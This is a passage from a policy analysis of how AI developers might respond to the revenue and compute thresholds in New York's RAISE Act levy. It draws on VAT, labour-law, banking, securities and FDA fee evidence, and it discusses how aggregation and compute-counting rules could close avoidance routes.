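A firm loses very little if it holds its sales down for one year and then crosses the threshold, but both the firm and its customers lose much more if it stops growing. In Finland, almost 25% of the firms in the €1,000 band just below the threshold were still in that band a year later, compared with about 10% in nearby bands.

Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024), in *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold*, studied this for British companies. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so a slowdown near the threshold might have nothing to do with VAT. Because the threshold rose each year, they could separate its effect from that of size by comparing companies with the same turnover at different distances from the threshold. For example, a company with £60,000 of turnover was at the threshold in 2005 but £13,000 below it in 2011.

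Growth began to slow about £22,000 below the threshold and remained slower for companies some way above it. Close to the threshold, growth was up to two percentage points lower, against an average of 7% a year across the sample. Growth in costs followed a similar pattern, which suggests that companies were really growing more slowly, not just hiding sales. To hide their costs as well, they would have had to conceal purchases and wages that their suppliers and employees also had records of.

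The companies were tiny. Among those that reported staff numbers, the median had two employees, and median growth in turnover was zero.

Companies that eventually crossed the threshold showed no slowdown on the way up, but Liu, Lockwood and Tam warn against concluding that fast-growing firms ignore thresholds. Companies that cross tend to have had several good years, which can hide a slowdown. When the researchers simulated 100,000 firms that all slowed down near a threshold, the average for the firms that crossed it showed no slowdown.

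They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 British firms carried out for the tax authority. Of the unregistered businesses near the threshold, 20% admitted taking action to stay below it. Among those, 47% had closed the business or stopped advertising, 21% had turned down work, and 10% had split the business. So about 2% of unregistered businesses near the threshold admitted to splitting. The true share may be higher, since some such splits are illegal.

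### France's rules for firms with 50 employees

The duties that begin at New York's $500 million threshold are more like French labour law than like VAT. When a French firm reaches 50 employees, several obligations begin together. In the period economists have studied most, the firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs.

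*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that the extra cost French firms face above 50 employees is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimate comes from fitting a model, in which better managers run larger firms, to the size distribution of all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The threshold keeps some good managers in charge of firms that are too small for them. Harju and colleagues reviewed this paper and a separate French study, and report that both found clear effects on firms' size and productivity.

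Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages cannot fall freely to offset the cost of the rules, and 1.3% if they can. The bunching just below 50 employees is much better established than either total.

A French employer can aim for 49 employees more precisely than an AI developer can aim for $499 million, because the employer can decide not to hire the next person.

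### Banks and listed companies

A company with $500 million in revenue has accountants and lawyers whose work includes knowing where thresholds are. In this respect, it is more like a large bank or listed company than a Finnish hairdresser.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, placed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones on those above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimates the cost of these rules from how they distorted the sizes of American banks. As in the invented example, the more a bank gives up to stay below a threshold, the more the rules above it must cost. The estimated costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

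American securities law often sets thresholds for listed companies by public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found significant bunching at several float thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. It estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. The rules had more effect on whether private companies went public than on whether listed companies went private, and they explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed companies.

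Both groups were closely supervised. Banks report their assets to regulators every quarter, and listed companies publish audited accounts. Supervision did not prevent the bunching, and we shouldn't expect it to, since a bank with $9.9 billion in assets breaks no rule, and neither would an AI developer with $499 million in revenue.

Banks also have unusually good control over the measure used to set the threshold. A bank near $10 billion can sell some loans or lend less. Banks are therefore a fair comparison for a company choosing the size of a training run, but a weaker one for a developer trying to steer its annual revenue. A listed company has much less control over its float, because the share price moves every day. Float thresholds still produced bunching, so firms may still try to stay below a threshold when their control is imperfect.

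### What carries over to AI developers

The VAT studies measured responses to notches that were very large for the firms affected. The table compares those notches with the one at New York's threshold, using the assumed levy of $2 million and the low and high assumptions about the cost of duties from the earlier calculations. The British figure assumes that a company pays 11% of its turnover in VAT, as the median registered company in Liu, Lockwood and Tam's sample did, and can't pass any of it on to customers.

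| Threshold | Cost of crossing it | Cost as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish VAT, €8,500 | €1,600 of compliance costs | 19% |
| UK VAT, £81,000 | £8,900 of VAT | 11% |
| New York, $500 million | $2 million levy and $1.5 million of duties | 0.7% |
| New York, $500 million | $2 million levy and $10 million of duties | 2.4% |

The New York notch is proportionally between a fifth and a twenty-seventh of the size of the notches in the VAT studies. Scaling up the bunching from either study to $500 million would therefore greatly overpredict the response. The same method applies, but the size of the response has to be estimated from the developer's own costs and profits.

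The share of taxpayers who stayed in the dominated range, which was half or more in Pakistan, does not carry over to AI developers either. Inattention was a large part of the explanation there, and a saving of $3.5 million is enough to get a finance director's attention. Some developers would probably still stay in the range because adjusting is difficult. Contracts run for years, and a sales team can't easily stop selling late in the year.

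The Finnish finding that firms respond to compliance duties as well as to money owed does apply to larger firms. The French, bank and float studies support it, because the thresholds they examine mostly trigger regulation rather than tax. A state that softened its levy but left costly duties at $500 million would therefore still have a notch there, much as Finland did after 2004. The stronger claim, that firms hardly care about the tax itself, may not hold for large developers. A monthly form takes up a sole trader's evenings and causes worry, which may matter more to them than the bill. A large developer pays staff to handle both, so a dollar of levy should matter to it about as much as a dollar of compliance.

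British and Finnish firms that registered voluntarily had little or no reason to stay below the VAT threshold. Similarly, New York's duties should matter less to a developer that already publishes and follows a safety framework.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao's comparison with the banks' own estimates is a reason to be cautious about the industry's figures for AI compliance costs. Companies that want lighter rules have an incentive to quote high figures, and anyone designing a levy who believed those figures would overestimate avoidance.

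Growth rate makes the largest difference. At 7% a year, a British company needs almost five years to get from £59,000, where growth starts to slow, to the £81,000 threshold, so it has plenty of time to decide whether to cross. A developer whose sales double every year grows by the same proportion in about five and a half months. The VAT growth results are therefore of little use for predicting how a developer will respond while it is growing rapidly, and more useful once its sales have levelled off.

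There are also too few developers for averages to be much help. A designer can predict what share of thousands of firms will bunch, but with a handful it is more useful to ask whether even one will have a reason to. Suppose that five developers (an invented number) will pass $500 million over the next few years, each at an unrelated moment in its growth. The table gives the chance that at least one of them has an annual total in the dominated range, using the two ranges calculated earlier.

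| Annual growth in revenue | Range of $4 million (levy only) | Range of $24 million (levy and $10 million of duties) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 5% | About 30% |
| 10% | About 35% | About 97% |

If developers keep doubling their revenue, probably none will ever fall in the range under a modest levy. If growth slows to 10% and the duties are expensive, at least one almost certainly will. These probabilities are for real responses to a revenue threshold. They don't apply to a compute threshold, which a company can target much more precisely.

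They also leave out reporting responses, for which the evidence from small firms is probably too reassuring. Avoidance on paper has a fixed cost, mostly for lawyers and accountants. A Finnish entrepreneur who stands to save €1,600 can't afford much legal advice, but a developer that stands to save $3.5 million every year can. Earlier research cited by Harju and colleagues found that large Japanese firms split themselves to stay below a VAT threshold. AI developers may try this too, even though Finnish sole proprietors did not.

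## Writing the revenue test so that a group cannot divide itself

Japan introduced a 3% VAT in April 1989, with a generous scheme for companies with annual sales of 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) or less. Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared company sizes before and after the change and found a cluster just below the limit. Onji (2006), a draft of the same paper, gives the detailed figures used here and attributes much of the response to groups that moved part of their business into a new company.

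The scheme saved each company little. Most companies could calculate the VAT they reclaimed as if their purchases were 80% of their sales, whatever the real figure. A company with sales of 500 million yen and purchases of 325 million would normally owe 5.25 million yen. Under the scheme it owed 3 million, saving 2.25 million (about $15,000). A company with slightly higher sales lost the whole benefit, so the limit was a notch.

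Onji used an annual survey of about 14,800 listed companies and their Japanese subsidiaries. Between 1988 and 1990, companies with sales near 475 million yen became 15.5% more common, while those with sales between 570 million and 990 million yen became less common. Splitting would produce this pattern, because a company with sales of up to 1 billion yen can fit under the 500 million yen limit by dividing in two. Onji found no such change between 1998 and 2000, when the limit was no longer 500 million yen.

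Onji then examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. Of those founded before the VAT began, 46% had sales of 500 million yen or less. The share rose to 53% among those founded under the new tax, then fell to 49% and 44% as the government made the scheme less generous. After allowing for industry, location, growth and other differences, Onji estimated that the tax accounted for 10.7% to 12.7% of the subsidiaries founded between July 1988 and March 1991. Most of the response came within a year and a half of the law taking effect.

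Smaller groups accounted for most of it, and Onji found no significant effect among the larger parents. The response was also not clearly stronger in the industries that gained most from the scheme. This weakens the case that tax was the cause, though groups in some of those industries may have been harder to divide.

Japan had an aggregation rule, but companies could easily avoid it. The rule counted a new company together with its parent only if the founders had paid for its shares with assets instead of cash and related parties closely held those shares. Even then, the tax office treated the new company separately in later years if it was in a different industry.

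The trucking group S-Line founded a subsidiary in November 1988, while the VAT bill was going through parliament. The new company had the same address, telephone number and representative as an existing subsidiary. The two subsidiaries' combined sales were 529 million yen, so a single company would have been 29 million over the limit. The new company was officially in a different industry, and the group held less than half of its voting shares. Onji could not confirm that S-Line had avoided tax, but inferred that it founded the company for that purpose.

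Many groups put their transport operations into separate companies, probably because a trucking unit can run without much contact with the rest of the business. An AI developer's sales department could be about as easy to separate. The research company would keep the model and license it to the sales company.

### A $1.2 billion group in three parts

Suppose an AI group with $1.2 billion of revenue divides itself into three companies with $400 million each. The table assumes a flat charge of $2 million on every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million.

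| Structure | Revenue counted for each company | Levy owed by the group |
|---|---|---|
| One company | $1.2 billion | $2 million |
| Three companies, no aggregation rule | $400 million | Nothing |
| Three companies, with an aggregation rule | $1.2 billion | $2 million for each company that has trained a frontier model |

Without an aggregation rule, the group also escapes the duties that begin at $500 million. If those cost $1.5 million a year, it saves $3.5 million a year in total. It would recover $1 million in legal fees for the reorganisation in under four months.

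Without aggregation, the group could avoid the levy even if it didn't divide its revenue evenly. It could put all its training in a company with no customers. That company would meet New York's compute test and another would meet the revenue test, but neither would meet both.

Adding up the revenue of related companies can also produce too high a total. Suppose a research company charges its sister company $250 million to use a model, and the sister company sells access to the public for $300 million. Their revenues add up to $550 million, although outside customers paid only $300 million. The RAISE Act counts what a developer and its affiliates "collectively had" in gross revenues, but it does not define gross revenues or mention sales within a group. A better rule would count only sales to outsiders, as companies do when they prepare accounts for a whole group.

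### Who controls whom

New York's aggregation rule depends on control, which the text published by the New York State Senate does not define either. The rule plainly covers wholly owned subsidiaries and their sister companies. Whether it covers less obvious cases could depend on whether control means holding most of the votes or having the practical power to direct the company.

A parent with 49% of a developer's voting shares can have practical control if the rest are spread among dozens of funds. For example, if the holders of 80% of the shares vote at a meeting, the parent casts 61% of the votes and can choose the board. But if a single rival holds the other 51%, the parent may have no control.

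In an equal joint venture, each owner can block decisions but cannot make them alone. Suppose the venture has trained a frontier model and has $200 million of revenue, while its two owners have $400 million each. If both owners control the venture, their revenue counts too and the total is $1 billion, but if neither does, the total is $200 million and the venture owes nothing. The Act includes joint ventures in the "persons" it covers, so the venture can be a frontier developer, but the Act does not settle who controls it. A regulator could rule that owners who must agree on major decisions each have control.

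A non-profit parent may own few shares, or none, and still appoint the company's board. The Act's definition of a person includes nongovernmental organisations, so a non-profit can be an affiliate, and its power over the board is a strong argument that it controls the company. It is less clear whether the donations it receives count as gross revenue. A company with $450 million in sales, whose non-profit parent receives $100 million in donations, might owe the levy only if the donations count.

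The affiliate rule depends on control, so it does not apply to an independent cloud company that resells a developer's model. Suppose a developer has $450 million in direct sales, and a cloud company sells another $200 million of access to the same model. Under an ordinary contract, the cloud company might pay the developer $120 million of that, bringing the developer's revenue to $570 million. Instead, the cloud company could keep the full $200 million and take $120 million off the developer's bill for computing power. The developer would make the same profit but could report only $450 million in revenue.

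A law could deal with this by counting anything of value that the developer receives in return for its model, including discounts under a separate contract. Counting the reseller's full $200 million would be simpler, but it would push some honest developers over the threshold. A developer that earned $300 million through independent resellers would cross it if those resellers charged customers $600 million.

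A research company could train a model and license it to a separate sales company for $50 million a year. The sales company takes in $900 million but has never trained a model. If one parent controls both companies, the law adds their revenues together. But if the same five funds each own 20% of both, no fund has a majority in either. New York might still be able to treat the five funds as one controlling person, because the Act's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". It would need evidence that the funds were coordinating, since funds often invest in the same companies without doing so.

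A spin-off separates the companies more completely. Suppose a developer with $700 million of revenue moves its $300 million consumer business into a new company and gives the new company's shares to its own shareholders. If a founder has most of the votes in both companies, they remain affiliates. If the shares are spread among thousands of unconnected shareholders, probably nobody controls either company, and the developer's revenue falls to $400 million. That may be a genuine separation, but it looks less so if the new company can use only the developer's model, or if the developer has an option to buy the new company back.

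New York may be able to settle these questions without new legislation. The office that administers the Act can make rules to implement it, and a rule defining control and gross revenues seems to fall within that power. A company could still challenge a definition that strayed too far from the ordinary meaning of those terms.

### Setting a fixed percentage

Some laws avoid arguments over control by setting a percentage of ownership. The United States requires licences for exports to foreign organisations on its Entity List. On 30 September 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended this requirement in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. The rule automatically covers any company if one or more listed organisations own at least 50% of it.

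*A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dechert, explains that the rule counts direct and indirect ownership and adds the owners' holdings together. Two listed companies that own 30% and 25% of a third would therefore bring it under the rule, even though neither owns a majority.

The agency suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through 10 January 2027. The suspension followed a trade agreement between the United States and China, so it is not evidence that the ownership test works badly.

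A 50% test is quick to apply and catches the ordinary subsidiary and the equal joint venture. It misses an owner with 49.9%, however much power that owner has, so it creates another notch at 50% ownership. The export rule covers companies that a listed entity owns, but not that entity's parent or sister companies. A developer's parent and sister companies may have most of the group's revenue, so a levy would need to cover them too.

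When ownership is hard to trace, some of the burden falls on innocent firms. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, an exporter must get a licence if it knows its customer has a listed owner but cannot find out how much that owner holds. This should be a smaller problem for a levy, because a developer usually knows more about its own shareholders than an exporter knows about a customer's.

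The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a model federal bill drafted by a co-author of the Carnegie Endowment paper on spending thresholds. It sets a lower percentage, defining control as holding at least 25% of the voting interests, having the right to appoint most of the board, or "otherwise exercising a controlling influence".

This definition covers the parent with 49% and the non-profit that appoints the board. But it would also count many start-ups together with their investors. Suppose a start-up with $20 million of revenue has trained a frontier model, and a technology company with $50 billion of revenue holds 26% of its votes. The start-up's total would be $50.02 billion. A flat levy of $2 million would take 10% of the start-up's own revenue, and the start-up could not make the investor pay.

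If the same investor held 26% of each of three start-ups, all three would be affiliates of one another, even if they were competitors. Taking investment from a large company could expose a small one to a levy and a set of duties, so the small company might turn the investment down or sell only 24%.

### How generic-drug fees treat related companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already charges companies an annual fee based on how many generic drug approvals they own, and a group of affiliated companies pays a single fee. According to the FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Amendments*, two companies are affiliates if one "controls, or has the power to control" the other, or if a third party has that power over both. The table gives the fees for fiscal year 2027, from RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

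| Approvals owned by the group | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | $192,729 |
| 6 to 19 | $770,916 |
| 20 or more | $1,927,291 |

A company with 20 approvals could save 60% of its fee by dividing them equally among four companies, if the FDA charged each company separately. In the FDA's example, one company has four approvals and its affiliate has 16. They would pay $963,645 in total if charged separately, but the FDA charges them as a group with 20 approvals, which costs twice as much.

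The test includes the power to control, so the FDA does not have to prove that a parent has used that power. The test can cover a parent with 49% of the votes if nobody else can outvote it. It still misses companies linked only by a contract, and someone has to examine each doubtful case.

Small companies can owe much more as a group than they would separately. A company with five approvals would pay $192,729 alone, but if it becomes affiliated with a company that has one approval, their combined fee is $770,916.

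The FDA also makes the group's debt hard to abandon. Any member can pay, but if nobody does, the FDA will not accept new applications from any of them, and their existing generic drugs become illegal to ship between states. Legislators could apply the same principle to an AI levy by making affiliates jointly responsible for any unpaid amount. Otherwise, a group could leave the debt with a research company that has no money.

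The next table shows whether each of the three tests would treat the companies in the cases above as affiliates. The answers for the export rule assume that a levy uses the rule's 50% ownership test as written.

| Arrangement | At least 50% owned | Controls, or has the power to control | 25% of votes, a board majority or controlling influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% stake, other owners scattered | No | Probably | Yes |
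| 49% stake, one other owner with 51% | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Equal joint venture | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Non-profit with few shares that appoints the board | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud reseller with no shares | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Research and sales companies with the same five owners | No | Only if the owners act together | Only if the owners act together |
| Spin-off with scattered shareholders | No | No | No |

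A reasonable compromise would treat anyone with more than 50% of the votes as having control. Between 25% and 50%, the law could presume control but let the developer show that somebody else makes the decisions. Below 25%, the state would have to prove control. The start-up in the example could then escape by showing that its founders choose the board. This requires case-by-case judgement, which would be expensive for thousands of Japanese companies but manageable for a regulator with only a few developers to examine.

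The law could also add together the revenue of two companies in which the same people hold most of the votes. This would cover the research and sales companies, and a new spin-off until enough of its shares had changed hands. But it would also combine unrelated companies that happened to have the same investors, so a designer might limit the rule to companies that use the same model.

### Which year's revenue counts

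A developer that cannot move revenue to another company may still be able to move it to another year. If the law does not specify an accounting method, the developer can do this without changing any contract. Suppose a customer signs a contract for a year's access on 1 December 2027 and pays $120 million in advance. On a cash basis, all $120 million is revenue for 2027. If the developer spreads the revenue over the period of service, only $10 million belongs to 2027. A developer with $450 million of other revenue that year would therefore have a total of $570 million on a cash basis, but $460 million if it spreads the payment.

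Ball avoids this ambiguity by defining research spending according to generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American accounting rules. A revenue test could do the same and also require developers to use audited figures and the same method every year.

Fixing the method doesn't stop a developer from starting a contract in January instead of December. By the earlier calculation of growth, delaying $3 million of contracts by a month costs about $25,000. With usage-based pricing, a developer could also offer customers a discount for waiting until January. The accounts would be correct because the sale would happen later.

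A longer measuring period helps a little. Ball's draft counts research spending over a rolling 36-month period. Suppose a revenue test did the same, with a threshold of $1.5 billion checked each December. The table shows how much revenue a developer with steady sales of $503 million a year would have to delay until the following January to stay below each threshold.

| Year | One-year threshold of $500 million | Three-year threshold of $1.5 billion |
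|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $9 million |
| 2 | $6 million | $9 million |
| 3 | $9 million | $9 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $18 million |

The three-year test makes it harder to start delaying revenue, but by the third year the developer has to delay the same amount under either test. Checking the total every month would be more effective, because the developer could no longer time its revenue around a single date. But a three-year total responds slowly to growth. A developer with revenues of $250 million, $500 million and $700 million in successive years would still have a total below $1.5 billion.

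New York's preceding-year rule has a milder version of the same delay, since a developer owes nothing for the year in which it first crosses the threshold. Japan's scheme used sales from two years earlier, so much of the benefit went to companies whose current sales were already above the threshold. Onji estimated that the total benefit to companies would have been 34% lower if the test had used current sales.

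The preceding-year rule also works poorly for new companies, which have no preceding year. In Japan, new companies were exempt from VAT for their first two years. A group of AI researchers could similarly start a company in January, take over an existing developer's customers, and train a frontier model of their own. The new company would have no revenue of its own from the preceding year. The old developer's revenue counts if it is still an affiliate, but it is unclear under the Act whether that revenue counts if the developer has been sold or dissolved. A successor rule would fix this by attributing a business's past revenue to whoever takes the business over.

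New York's text does not specify whether "its affiliates" means those the developer had in the preceding year or those it has now. If only present affiliates count, a developer could remove a full year of a subsidiary's revenue from its total by selling the subsidiary on 31 December, and it might even arrange to buy the subsidiary back in February. If the law instead counted each company's revenue for the months of the preceding year when it was an affiliate, selling a subsidiary on the last day would remove almost none of its revenue.

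The drug fees show why a single date is risky. The FDA bases each group's fee on the approvals the group owns on 1 October, so owners can reduce their fees by transferring approvals just before then. *GDUFA IV* (Gingery, 2026) reported that the agency now wants to change the ownership deadline.

### When developers gain by combining

Owners of generic-drug approvals have also found a way to pay less by combining. The top fee is flat, so a company with 2,000 approvals pays the same as one with 20. FDA Law Blog's *ANDA Arbitrage & the New ANDA Holder Program Fee Under GDUFA II* (2017) described a new company, ANDA Repository, that offered to take over approvals for drugs that their owners no longer sold. (An ANDA is an abbreviated new drug application, the usual route to approval for a generic drug.)

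In the 2018 fiscal year, the top fee was $1,590,792 and the lowest was $159,079. Thirty hypothetical small companies paying separately would have owed almost $4.8 million. If they had all transferred their approvals to one company, it would have owed a single top fee, or about $53,000 for each of them. FDA Law Blog's *What's in Your Wallet?* (2018) reported that a real company, ANDA Repository, paid one flat fee and charged its customers significantly less than they would have paid themselves.

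Lachman Consultants' *Could Seismic Changes Come to GDUFA IV Fees* (2026) reports that a couple of companies were doing this as a business by 2026, and calls them "parking lots". The FDA told the industry that its fee tiers encouraged "transfers of ownership designed to avoid fee liability", though it accepted that companies also have legitimate reasons to transfer approvals. The agency proposed charging for each approval instead, up to a maximum number per owner.

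Charging for each approval would remove most of the gain from combining. The maximum would restore some of it, since an owner that had reached the maximum could take on more approvals without paying more. Congress has to renew the programme by the end of September 2027, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s GDUFA IV commitment letter supports onshoring of generic drug manufacturing*.

A flat levy on AI developers would create the same incentive. Suppose five developers split a $10 million bill, paying $2 million each. If two combine and count as one payer, each of the four payers owes $2.5 million. The pair saves $1.5 million, and each of the other three pays $500,000 more. If the levy were a fixed $2 million per payer, the pair would save $2 million at the state's expense.

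Rival laboratories are unlikely to merge for $1.5 million. They also could not copy the drug companies' parking lots exactly. A drug fee depends on who owns the approval now, but under New York's law a company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer after selling it. The laboratories could still set up a joint company to train future models for all of them. But the Act also covers a person who "initiated the training", so New York could argue that each laboratory that ordered a model was itself a frontier developer.

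Combining is much easier for a group that already owns several laboratories. Suppose three of its subsidiaries have each trained a frontier model. The whole group's revenue counts towards each subsidiary's total, so each is a large frontier developer and could owe a separate share. The Act doesn't say whether affiliates pay once or several times. If they pay separately, the group can save money in future by doing all its training in one subsidiary. If the group pays once, as groups of drug companies do, independent developers have a reason to become affiliates.

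Charging in proportion to revenue would remove both incentives, because two companies' shares would add up to the share of the combined company. The state would have to count each dollar of revenue only once. If it used the group's full $1.2 billion to calculate the share of each of three subsidiaries, it would charge the group as though it had $3.6 billion.

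## Counting compute so that a training run cannot be divided

New York charges only developers that meet both its tests, so a group with billions in revenue owes nothing if none of its companies meets the compute test. Suppose company A trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations. It then gives the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to its affiliate B, which continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither company exceeded the threshold on its own.

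Dividing the run this way is much cheaper than settling for a smaller model. The weights are a computer file, so B can continue training where A stopped, and the group still gets the model it wanted. With a levy of $2 million and duties that cost $1.5 million, the group would save $3.5 million a year. If the law counted each company's compute separately, there would be no limit to the size of model a group could train this way. Ten affiliates that each used slightly less than 10^26 operations could train a single model with almost 10^27.

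Dividing a training run helps only a group that has never trained a frontier model, because a developer that has trained one still counts as a frontier developer. Concealing a frontier training run across many sites would cost far more than any plausible levy, so it makes no sense as a way to avoid one.

### The compute clauses of the RAISE Act

Whether the group owes anything depends on how the Act defines a frontier model and a frontier developer.

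The finished model is probably a frontier model. The text published by the New York State Senate counts both the original run and later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". B modified a preceding model, and the clause does not require the same company to have done the original run. The total is therefore 7 × 10^25 plus 5 × 10^25, or 1.2 × 10^26. B could reply that "the developer" means a single company that did both stages, but the words "a preceding foundation model" do not specify whose model it must be.

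The definition of a frontier developer is harder to meet. A person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, qualifies only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A used 7 × 10^25 operations and B used 5 × 10^25, so neither passes the threshold alone. Read literally, the clause means that the frontier model has no frontier developer.

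The affiliate rule does not fill this gap, because it appears only in the revenue test. A court might even decide that because legislators included affiliates in one definition, they left them out of the other on purpose.

The state's best argument is that a group acting in concert counts as a person, as in the earlier case of the five funds. As a group, A and B trained the model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If their parent company planned both stages, approved both budgets and told B to start from A's weights, it would be hard to deny that they acted in concert. The state could also argue that the parent itself is the frontier developer, since it initiated the training and intended to use the full amount of compute through its subsidiaries. Both arguments are weaker if B decided on its own, a year later, to build on A's model.

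| Who adds the 5 × 10^25 operations | Is anyone a frontier developer? |
|---|---|
| A itself | Yes. This is settled, because A used the whole 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Affiliate B, under a joint plan | Arguable, with a strong case that A and B acted in concert |
| Affiliate B, by its own later decision | Arguable, with a weaker case |
| A contractor that A pays | Arguable, though A probably "has used" the computing power it paid for |
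| An unrelated company that downloads A's model | Probably not |

The requirement that the person has used the compute also protects many people, though its effect in the last row may look like a drafting mistake. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a student fine-tunes it with 10^19 more. The total for the student's version is more than 10^26 operations, so without the requirement the student could count as a frontier developer and have a frontier developer's reporting duties.

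It would therefore be better to keep the requirement but also count the compute of related companies. The office that administers the Act could try to do this with a rule that defines the computing power a person "has used" to include what its affiliates used on the same model. A developer might object that the rule adds an affiliate clause the legislature left out, so an amendment to the Act would be safer.

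Such a clause should add up the compute behind each model, not all the compute in the group. If three affiliates each train a separate model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the group has used 1.8 × 10^26, but it has no model above the threshold. If two of the affiliates then merge their models by averaging the weights, the resulting model has 1.2 × 10^26 operations behind it and exceeds the threshold. It is unclear how New York's clause, which refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", applies to a model with two predecessors.

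### How the European Union counts

The EU's compute threshold is 10^25 operations, so we can apply its rules to the example by dividing the figures by ten. A then uses 7 × 10^24 operations and B adds 5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives it general abilities. Anything done to the model afterwards by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model. (The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) If B is working for A, the two stages therefore count as one model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If a consortium has a model developed, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

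A different rule applies if B is working for itself. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of 7 × 10^24 is about 2.3 × 10^24, and B used more than twice that, so B is a provider. B must then add A's compute to its own, which again gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, because the guidelines count the operations used to produce any existing weights that a developer starts from or merges. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the one-third rule applies only to outside modifiers, so an original provider can't use it to turn its own later training into a new model.

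The one-third rule leaves a gap for smaller additions. Suppose A publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company, C, adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the 10^25 threshold, but neither company automatically takes on the extra duties. A's own model is below the threshold, and C is not a provider because it added only 22% of the original model's compute. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, since adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives 10^25.

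An affiliate could try to use this gap by claiming to be independent. The guidelines have no affiliate clause for compute either. Whether a modifier is really separate from the original provider is a case-by-case judgement, and control over the weights may be an important factor. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold. That discretion makes the gap less serious for safety duties, but it would work badly for a levy, because developers need to know in advance whether they will owe it.

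Keeping the original figure secret does not help a modifier. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into a model that is not classified as posing systemic risk, the limit falls to a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. That is about one-seventieth of the limit B would face if it knew A's figure.

Even so, few companies should become providers this way at present. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it happens only in exceptional circumstances.

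### Estimates that fall on either side of a threshold

A provider can estimate its compute by either of two methods in the guidelines. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, run for 30 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

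The other method uses the design of the model. For many large language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens, comes to 9.6 × 10^24.

These two figures differ by only 8%, so they could easily be estimates of the same training run, but only one is above the EU threshold. The European Commission lets providers choose their method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. A provider that considers both estimates reasonable can honestly report the lower one. With a 30% margin, the true total behind a reported 9.6 × 10^24 could be almost 1.25 × 10^25.

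Under a flat charge, the difference between the two methods' compute counts could determine whether a developer pays anything. A levy should therefore either specify one method or require both and use the higher result.

### Whether the EU rules have changed

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, bases its enforcement on the guidelines. It can also amend or withdraw them.

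The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of the main changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects how developers count compute. The briefing also gives dates of 28 April and 18 July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models. The European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, and its download page still offered the 2025 documents in August 2026. The 2026 dates may be mistakes, but anyone relying on the guidelines should check for a newer edition.

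### Counting the whole project

Disagreements over what to count make a much larger difference than the choice between two methods of estimating it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything technical that a developer spends on a project, including preparing data, evaluating the model's capabilities, and training versions that are later discarded. They argue that once a low total is worth money, developers will move work into whatever category the rules leave out.

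Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They say this figure left out the cost of a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to improve V3.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by large AI developers, favours a narrower count. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and recomputation. (Developers recompute intermediate results that they discarded during training to save memory.) The Forum would also let the method of calculation vary with the context.

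The EU guidelines are somewhere in between. They generally count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A provider that generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out recomputation, evaluations, and experiments that helped only by teaching its researchers something.

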